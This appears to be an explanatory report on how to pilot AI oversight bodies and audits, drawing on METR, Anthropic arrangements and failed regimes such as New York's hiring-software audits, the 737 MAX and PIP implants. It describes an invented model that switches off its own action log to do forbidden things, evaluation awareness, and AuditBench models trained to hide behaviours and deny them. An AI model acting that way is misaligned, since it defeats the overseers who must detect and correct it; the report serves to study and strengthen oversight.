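# Piloting oversight institutions before trusting them with powerful AI systems

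## What does it mean to pilot an oversight institution?

An oversight institution for artificial intelligence is a public or private body that examines AI developers or their systems and reports or acts on what it finds. It mainly examines frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A pilot is a limited trial of such an institution, or of one of its procedures, to learn whether and how to use it more widely. It tests whether the institution's staff would notice a dangerous model and whether anyone would act, while a test of the model itself checks whether the model is dangerous.

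Several kinds of organization already do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Faculty, a commercial auditor, is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It will evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards under a deal announced in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The European AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These categories overlap in practice, as METR receives money from the AI Security Institute and has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

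An audit regime is the set of rules that determines who is audited, who does the auditing, what access the auditors get, who pays and what consequences follow. A testing protocol is narrower. It is the written procedure for testing an AI system, including the safeguards during the test and the method of scoring results. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and split every audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different bodies can take different steps. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. A pilot is meant to measure how well a regime works, whereas this comparison only describes who does what.

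### The links that must hold

Oversight depends on seven links: access, competence, independence, detection, truthful reporting, a decision that follows, and the overseer's own security. To see why all of them matter, suppose a developer uses a new model inside the company to run long software jobs. In one job out of 200, the model switches off the log of its own actions and then does something its instructions forbid. The developer's staff have not noticed this when an outside auditor arrives.

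The behaviour appears only in long internal jobs, so the auditor needs the records of those jobs. The public version of the model and a week of short conversations won't reveal it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. They propose four "assurance levels" for audits. Auditors rely on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

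An auditor who has the records still needs the competence to recognize that a forty-second gap in a log is not a server fault, and that competence is scarce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise first among what evaluators need, and includes in it an understanding of how evaluations themselves go wrong.

An auditor may also understand the gap but call it a "minor logging irregularity" because the company pays for the audit and the contract is up for renewal. Stein and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, argue that private auditors do poor work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. An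 organization that takes no fee may still not be fully independent. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but its research uses large amounts of free model access that those companies provide and could withdraw.

Detection is the most measurable link. An audit's sensitivity is the share of real problems it finds, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound cases it wrongly flags. If a fault occurs in 0.5% of jobs and the auditor reads the records of 100 jobs chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains the fault is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. To reach 95%, the auditor must read about 600. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every instance on sight and that the model behaves as usual during the audit. The second assumption is shaky because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can change how it behaves. Developers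 can adapt too, since a company that can read an auditor's test questions can work out what the auditor is looking for. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that it is hard to trust either the independence or the results of evaluators who lack privacy.

Even if the auditor finds the fault and reports it honestly, what reaches the public depends on the contract, especially on the redaction right, a developer's right to remove non-public information from an assessor's report. Two reviews that METR published sixteen days apart show how much the wording matters. Both concern Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 (a risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are, with the evidence for it). The earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026),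 states that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the later one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. When a developer can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so even if those contain no redactions, readers learn little about what else exists.

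A contract cannot show whether the auditor reported truthfully, so someone needs to check the report with a second, independent measurement, called a back-check. In the invented case, another team would read a sample of the same job records.

Someone then has to act on the findings. The report on the missing logs might go to a committee with no power to withdraw the wider permissions that the company gave the model the day before. Stein and colleagues advise developers to decide before an audit which results will trigger which actions. METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude lacked such terms. After people began to describe METR as the models' auditor, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that the work had been "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". However good its testers were, METR had too little access for a proper evaluation, no right under its agreements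 to tell outsiders what it found, and no formal assurance that its findings would inform a decision to release.

The overseer's own security is easy to forget because a leak need not stop the auditor's finding from getting through, but leaks do other damage. A stolen draft about the missing logs shows whoever reads it how to switch them off, and a developer whose secrets have leaked will share fewer files the next time. METR (2026) has described two near-misses. In March 2026, attackers found an application that a researcher had put on the public internet with a faulty login, asked an AI agent running there for its access key, and used the key for three weeks. The credits they consumed would have cost about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work involves very heavy use and many odd errors, and partly because the credits were free and had no spending limit. In May,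 while other attackers were probing METR's systems, a bug left unpublished evaluation data accessible, and some sensitive data from non-public models had been put in the same database by mistake. METR believes that nobody took any sensitive data in either incident.

If each of the seven links held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold a little under half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). This is only a rough estimate, because failures tend to occur together. A company that withholds records, for example, is also more likely to fight over the report. If six links were at 95% and one at 30%, the chain would hold in about 22% of cases, and perfecting the six good links would raise that only to 30%. A pilot that tests the links people already trust will therefore look encouraging but provide very little information about whether the whole chain would hold.

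### Five kinds of trial

People use the word "pilot" for exercises that have little in common. The table sorts them by the links they put under load.

| Trial | What happens | Links it can test | Links it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Participants talk through an invented case, with no real system or records | The rules for access, reporting and security; who decides | Competence with real evidence, detection, independence |
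| Mock audit | Auditors run the procedure on a prepared case whose faults the organisers know | Competence, detection, accuracy of the report | Access to an unwilling company, independence under commercial pressure, a real decision |
| Voluntary live pilot | Auditors examine a real developer that has agreed to take part | Practical access, competence, reporting terms, security | Access against resistance, a binding decision; detection, unless someone plants faults |
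| Staged rollout | A government or company introduces a body or duty in steps, each wider or more binding than the last | Potentially all seven, at the stakes of the current step | Any link at the higher stakes of later steps |
| Regulatory sandbox | Firms try a product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed or clarified | The regulator's competence and detection, if someone measures them | Access, reporting and decisions where a firm resists |

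A tabletop exercise can reveal in an afternoon that people disagree about who has the authority to act. The organisers gather the developer, the auditor and the responsible officials in a room, tell them about the missing logs, and ask who can stop the model from running tonight. If they name three different people, the decision link is broken. Small rehearsals like this are already routine in some places. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes live mock questioning, in which new staff practise answering awkward questions without giving away a developer's secrets. METR also keeps and reviews a log of slips and near-misses.

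A mock audit is useful because the organisers know the right answers. They can plant known defects, called seeded faults, where auditors should find them, then count how many the auditors catch and how many sound cases they flag by mistake. No other trial measures sensitivity and false alarm rates so directly. But mock audits are artificial. An invented fault may be easier to spot than a real one, and no participant stands to lose a contract or a product launch.

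In a voluntary live pilot, the overseer examines a real company that has agreed to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from one, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. Such pilots show what auditors can get from a company that is willing to help. When METR reviewed an earlier pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, all its non-public evidence came through the company, in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Unless someone has planted faults for the auditor to find, a clean result may mean either that the developer is sound or that the auditor missed a problem.

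A staged rollout lets the people running it learn how an oversight body behaves once its findings are binding, provided that they pause to check instead of just following a timetable. They can do this at stage gates, which are decision points between steps, with criteria fixed in advance for continuing, changing or stopping. For instance, auditors might have to find 80% of seeded faults before the audit becomes a condition of release. Access can also be staged, and Stein and colleagues suggest that developers expand access in stages as a set of trusted auditors forms.

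Unlike other kinds of pilot, a regulatory sandbox usually tests the firm's product rather than the regulator. Fifty firms could go through a sandbox and be satisfied with it without anyone learning whether the supervisors can spot a dangerous defect. A sandbox tests the regulator only if someone measures the supervisors' performance, for example by planting a defect in one application or by giving two supervisory teams the same file and comparing their conclusions.

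### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI companies have promised outside oversight before the procedures for it are settled. Six companies have pledged to the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Some of the new arrangements use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. When Anthropic announced its own arrangement, it acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

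There is also little systematic oversight of the auditors themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but people without that interest have raised the same problem. Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, like the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. They also call for early pilots of the two assurance levels that nobody can yet deliver.

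Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, which would also let other scientists judge how good the investigators are.

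This is a serious problem for any pilot meant to measure detection, because an auditor's sensitivity cannot be measured until people agree on what counts as a fault, and for the gravest risks they do not. Seeded faults help only with the kinds of failure that someone has already thought to seed. The objection applies much less to the other links. A trial can already establish whether auditors received the records they asked for, whether the company could veto the report, who had to act on it and how well the auditors guarded their keys, even though the science of AI risk is unsettled.

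## How have untested oversight regimes failed?

Three oversight regimes outside frontier AI have failed and left enough evidence to trace which part of each failed. New York City required audits of hiring software, the US government let Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft on its behalf, and European law relied on private certifiers to check breast implants. All three had rules, reviewers and paperwork, but as far as the public record shows, nobody had deliberately tested the parts that later failed.

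### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, made New York City the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers software that screens job candidates or employees up for promotion. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. The idea was that publishing the results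 would lead job seekers to avoid biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones.

Access failed first, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other evidence. All three conditions depend on how the employer uses the tool internally, so two employers can run identical software and only one of them needs an audit. If an employer decides that it is outside the law, there is no formal way to challenge that decision. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, points out that a company is not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role.

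In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The search covered 391 employers and, with follow-up emails to the companies, turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Only 26 companies answered the emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

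Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, have judged its tool out of scope, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Without knowing how many employers the law covers, nobody can calculate a compliance rate or tell whether the law reduces discrimination.

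The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a rational motive, because a poor ratio could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The researchers estimate that the fines would be at most about $547,500 a year.

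Even the audits that employers did publish were hard to find and use. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. This took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central repository, and some employers and auditors had overwritten the previous year's audit with the new one. The collection covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most of the audits reported no violation of the four-fifths rule, but so much demographic data was missing that many of the tools could still have violated it.

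The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement, and it waited for complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had not received many complaints. Mayuga attributed this to the previous administration (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Hoodline (2026) reports two complaints in the two years that state auditors later examined. The low number is weak evidence of good behaviour, since rejected candidates seldom know whether software played a part.

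The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and in December 2025 judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

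The Comptroller's auditors then rechecked the published audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, the department had caught about 6% of them. Its reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published something, so neither review could catch an employer that had published nothing.

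Sources disagree about whether the department could have gone looking for silent employers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it is allowed to enforce proactively but rarely does. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so few, or to set up ways of finding violations without them. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff, a research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

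The city could have discovered most of this cheaply before July 2023. Writing to 30 employers to ask whether the law covered them would probably have exposed the scope problem. If three-quarters of calls are misrouted, the chance that at least one of five test calls reveals the problem is 1 − 0.25^5, or 99.9%. Two teams reading the same dozen audits would have found the gap in competence. The city would have had to choose the employers itself, because a trial with volunteers would have attracted companies that already considered themselves covered and would have missed the law's biggest flaw.

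### Boeing's certifying staff and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers because it lacks the staff to do it all. Since 2009, Boeing has done this work under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, in which Boeing employees known as authorized representatives judge whether parts of a design meet the rules. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and manages them. Stein and colleagues found heavy public involvement in aviation, but for the 737 MAX some of that involvement was nominal because Boeing employees did the checking on the FAA's behalf.

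The FAA approved the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. The aircraft carried new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both crashed. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

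The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure then investigated for 18 months. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), lists "conflicted representation" among the main causes, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. Boeing was rushing to compete with the Airbus A320neo. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorized representatives (Boeing's certifying staff) who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

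The committee's staff also found cases in which authorized representatives did not pass on important information. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and described the outcome as catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives knew of the result, but none told the FAA, and the rules did not clearly require them to.

The FAA was also poorly placed to find out for itself. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. The panel, too, saw signs of undue pressure on those employees. Independence failed inside the FAA as well as inside Boeing. FAA management overruled some objections from the agency's own specialists "at the behest of Boeing", according to the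 committee, as quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked.

These problems came to light only after two crashes. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, complained that the FAA and Boeing had both judged the certification "compliant", adding that "it was compliant and people died" (AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). A trial that checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure would have produced the same verdict.

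A better trial could have caught part of the problem. If the organisers had given a few authorized representatives the simulator result as an exercise and asked whom they would tell, the missing duty to report would have come up quickly. The ratio of 45 to 1,500 was clear without a trial. But an exercise would presumably have missed the pressure, because most participants would pass on bad news when no airline is waiting for its aircraft and no manager is watching the schedule. People doing the real job did report the pressure in a survey, but the FAA still approved the aircraft four months later.

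### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Before selling a high-risk medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer must have it certified by a notified body, a private firm that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, which reviewed the design file for PIP's silicone breast implants and checked the company's quality system. According to the facts before the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. In that period it never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

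The file described an approved medical gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The auditors were therefore checking a file that accurately described only a minority of PIP's implants. Similarly, nuclear inspectors in Iraq had visited declared sites while an undeclared programme went on elsewhere.

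Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010 the French medicines regulator inspected the factory, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received them. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

It was harder to settle whether TÜV Rheinland had done anything wrong, and more than a decade after the scandal courts were still working out what the certifier's job had been. A German patient argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements.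 Germany's highest civil court then dismissed the patient's claim. French courts reached conflicting decisions, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

If the organisers had tried out this regime on a cooperative factory, they would have concluded that it was sound, because the factory would have shown the auditors the right gel, the right records and a working quality system. To find the flaw, they needed a trial in which the factory cheated. For instance, they could have asked a volunteer factory to swap the contents of a few drums, then had the auditors visit with the usual notice. Such a trial could have shown that the procedure lacked a simple comparison of gel purchases with implant sales. If a company buys enough approved gel for 10,000 implants and sells 50,000, something is wrong, even if its records look correct. The EU eventually changed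 its rules, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

### What a dry run can and cannot expose

The table sorts the faults by whether an honest dry run, in which everyone cooperates and nobody has much to lose, would probably have revealed them.

| Fault | Case | Would an honest dry run reveal it? |
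|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Local Law 144 | Yes, if the organisers choose the participants |
| Complaints do not reach the regulator | Local Law 144 | Yes |
| The regulator's reviewers miss defects | Local Law 144 | Yes, if a second team checks the same files |
| Certifying staff have no clear duty to report | 737 MAX | Yes |
| The regulator has too few people | 737 MAX | Yes |
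| The procedure includes no product tests or checks of purchases | PIP | The gap, yes; its consequences, no |
| Companies withhold bad results | Local Law 144 | No, because nothing in the trial can cost them a lawsuit |
| Certifying staff keep quiet to protect a schedule | 737 MAX | No |
| Managers at the regulator overrule their experts | 737 MAX | No |
| The company hides evidence from its auditors | PIP | No |

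The last four rows show why a successful pilot does not establish that a regime will withstand commercial pressure or deliberate fraud, and nobody should present it as if it did. Making the pilot somewhat larger does not solve the problem. If one manufacturer in 100 is committing fraud, a pilot with 30 manufacturers chosen at random has only a 26% chance of including at least one fraudulent firm (1 − 0.99^30), and the chance is probably lower with volunteers. Even if the pilot includes one, the auditors may miss it, and the organisers will then record a clean result.

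A test in which someone pretends to cheat, like any test with seeded faults, covers only the tricks that its organisers think of. It can show that auditors would miss a swapped drum, but not how far a company would go to hide one if its survival depended on it, or whether an auditor who found the drum would still report it with a contract at stake.

A dry run can expose some faults in AI oversight more easily than others. It can settle in a day, for example, whether a rule covers a model used only inside the company. Deception is much harder to test for, because audits that could rule it out are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are nonetheless right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

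Failing a dry run is strong evidence against an oversight regime, because a regulator that loses three in four calls on a quiet day will not do better in a crisis. Passing is much weaker evidence in the regime's favour, because TÜV Rheinland's procedure would have passed too.

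## How is a pilot designed so that it can find flaws?

A pilot can find flaws only if it has a real chance of producing a bad result and its organisers would recognise that result as bad. A trial of TÜV Rheinland's procedure in an honest factory would have had almost no chance of producing a bad result. Before the first audit, the organisers name the link they are testing, write down what would count as failure, decide which results would make them continue, change or stop, and choose the cases. They then measure the results and publish them, whether good or bad.

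One US government pilot skipped several of these steps. GAO's *DATA Act Section 5 Pilot Design Issues Need to Be Addressed* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined a trial meant to cut paperwork for federal contractors. The plan did not specify which data to collect, how to analyse them or whether the results would apply beyond the participants. The White House budget office revised the plan two months after the report, according to GAO, but by then the wider pilot had been running for a year.

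*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) contains a proposal detailed enough to show how the steps might work for AI. It addresses the worry that staff at AI companies approve work they no longer understand. AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the public AI projects covered by the paper, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by more than half since early 2024.

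In a comprehension audit, outside auditors pick a piece of research work, such as a change to how the company trains a model. They study its code and records, then spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Between them, they must be able to explain the design, code, process, findings and analysis, and the auditors grade each of these five areas. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since even experts often can't. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work.

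### Deciding what would count as failure

The proposed pilot would test the detection link, which is whether auditors can tell people who understand their work from people who don't. It would not test the decision link, because the developer would promise only to review the findings and respond to them. That seems reasonable for a first trial, as long as nobody later cites the pilot as evidence that a failed audit stops a release.

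Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case. A team lead fluently describes a system that ranks experimental models, and says it ignores test runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early can outrank a completed one, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, but the pilot itself would have failed if the auditor had accepted the lead's fluent first answer. The organisers need to write down that second kind of failure too.

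Vets who certify that a country is free of a cattle disease face a similar problem. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists four things to define first: what counts as a case, in which population, over what period, and how common the disease must be before the survey should detect it. A comprehension pilot might count a failing grade in any area as a case, cover all research work at one developer for one quarter, and aim to detect failures if they affect at least 10% of that work.

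The organisers also need criteria for what happens next. Bodkin and colleagues would register theirs in advance. Two auditors should agree on at least 90% of grades, preparation should fit the time budget in 90% of audits, and 90% of meetings should take place on schedule. These are sensible tests of whether the procedure is workable, but a pilot could meet all of them without the auditors detecting anything. A fuller set might look like this, with thresholds invented for illustration:

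| Measure | Continue | Change and retest | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults found, out of 20 | 16 or more | 10 to 15 | 9 or fewer |
| Sound cases wrongly failed, out of 20 | 2 or fewer | 3 to 5 | 6 or more |
| Record requests met in full and on time, out of 10 | 9 or 10 | 6 to 8 | 5 or fewer |

Medical researchers use similar traffic-light tables to decide whether a small trial should lead to a large one. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, warn that researchers who set the criteria after seeing the results tend to judge their trial a success. They also advise treating thresholds as guidelines, because small samples produce noisy rates. That advice is riskier for an oversight body, whose sponsors may badly want a "continue" verdict. Organisers who depart from a threshold should at least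 publish the reason.

A pilot's designers should also decide in advance how to treat a missing measurement. *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* reports a trial in which only 11% of eligible people joined, below the stop threshold of 20%. The researchers could not assess another criterion, whether caregivers kept using what they had learned, because too few caregivers had filled in their logs. In an audit pilot, the safest choice would be to treat a missing result like that as a reason not to continue.

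### How many cases to audit

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a developer's research projects would fail a perfect audit, and that real auditors notice a failing project with probability *s*, the audit's sensitivity. One randomly chosen audit then detects a failure with probability *ps* and detects nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. If the cases are independent, all *n* audits detect nothing with probability (1 − *ps*)^*n*, so:

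chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

For a 90% chance of detecting at least one failure, *n* must be at least ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *ps*). The table gives the number of audits for several failure rates.

| True failure rate | Audits needed if auditors notice every failure | Audits needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |

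Bodkin and colleagues assume a failure rate of 10% and perfect detection, which gives them 22 audits. At least two outside auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the developer works, then do roughly two audits a week. The pilot would take three months in all. With four staff in each 90-minute meeting, the meetings would take 132 staff hours. In total, the pilot would take about 150 hours for the developer, not counting onboarding and setting up access, and about 1,000 for the auditors.

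That is a small burden for a frontier developer, but it assumes that the auditors notice every failure. If they notice only half, 22 audits have a 68% chance of catching one. Raising that chance to 90% takes 45 audits, or almost six months at the same pace. At a failure rate of 1%, even perfect auditors would need more than two years to reach 90%, so a pilot of this size can reveal little about rare failures.

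The formula also holds only if the organisers choose cases at random and failures are independent. If understanding varies by team and the 22 audits cover only four teams, the pilot has in effect examined four cases, and its chance of including a failing team is about 34%. Auditors are more likely to find failures if they start where they most expect them, such as in a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers have been commenting less. Meletis and colleagues recommend the same approach for detecting animal disease. But the organisers can't use targeted audits to estimate the failure rate across the whole company, so they should report them separately from the random ones.

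A developer that draws up its own list of projects can leave some out, much as New York employers decided for themselves whether the hiring law covered them. Bodkin and colleagues concede that secret projects could escape audits, but argue that frontier research needs so much computing power that the company must track its use. Auditors could therefore sample from those records instead of a list that managers supply.

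### What a clean result would mean

If all 22 audits find nothing, the failure rate could still be substantial. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with zero events is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of patients or, here, audits. For 22 audits this is about 13%, or one project in eight. If the auditors notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 25%. Even if they caught every failure, lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean audits.

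Finding one failure in 22 also gives little information about the failure rate, since that result is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 23%. But it does show that failures occur at this developer and that the auditors can catch at least some of them.

Outright failures may be too rare to count, so the pilot proposed by Bodkin and colleagues would also record smaller gaps in understanding. If the auditors find few of those, the staff may understand their work well, or the audit may be unable to detect ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot "cannot distinguish between these". More audits of the same kind would not help, because when *s* is zero, the chance of a detection is zero for any *n*.

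### Planting faults

Seeded faults resolve the tie because they measure *s* directly. In a comprehension pilot, the developer could ask some volunteers to present and defend, as their own, an AI-written component they have only skimmed. Other volunteers would present work of similar size that they know thoroughly. The auditors would know that some cases were planted, but not which.

If 16 of 20 unprepared teams fail, *s* (the share of unprepared teams caught) is about 0.8, and 22 clean audits put the real failure rate below roughly 16%. If only four fail, *s* is about 0.2, the limit rises to about 64%, and the clean result is practically worthless. The sound cases measure the false alarm rate, and the tolerable rate depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

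Even 20 planted cases give only a rough measurement of sensitivity. An audit with a true sensitivity of 60% has only a 5% chance of finding 16 or more, so requiring 16 would keep out most weak audits. But an audit with a true sensitivity of 80% would fall short 37% of the time, so it makes sense to retest audits that score in a middle band. Using 20 planted and 20 sound cases would also nearly triple the number of audits, so organisers may have to settle for ten of each. However, finding all ten planted cases would show only that sensitivity is above 74%, at 95% confidence.

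*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a large set of seeded faults for testing audits of models. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat access and in 58% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in 87% of attempts on some of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped little on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. An auditor's measured sensitivity therefore depends on which faults are planted, and organisers who plant easy ones will overestimate it. Every model in the main test had a planted behaviour, so the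 success rates don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

Organisers must also check that each planted fault is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 models from the same collection. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor had missed the behaviour in the other six, the reason might have been poor planting rather than poor auditing.

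Auditors who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, so the best planted cases look like ordinary work. A national study in 1977 found that laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a crime laboratory in Houston disguised its tests. A quality division separate from the laboratory's technical sections invented suspects, packed the evidence as the police would and sent it through the police property room. Staff volunteers had their fingerprints entered in the local database under false names. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 of these cases. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

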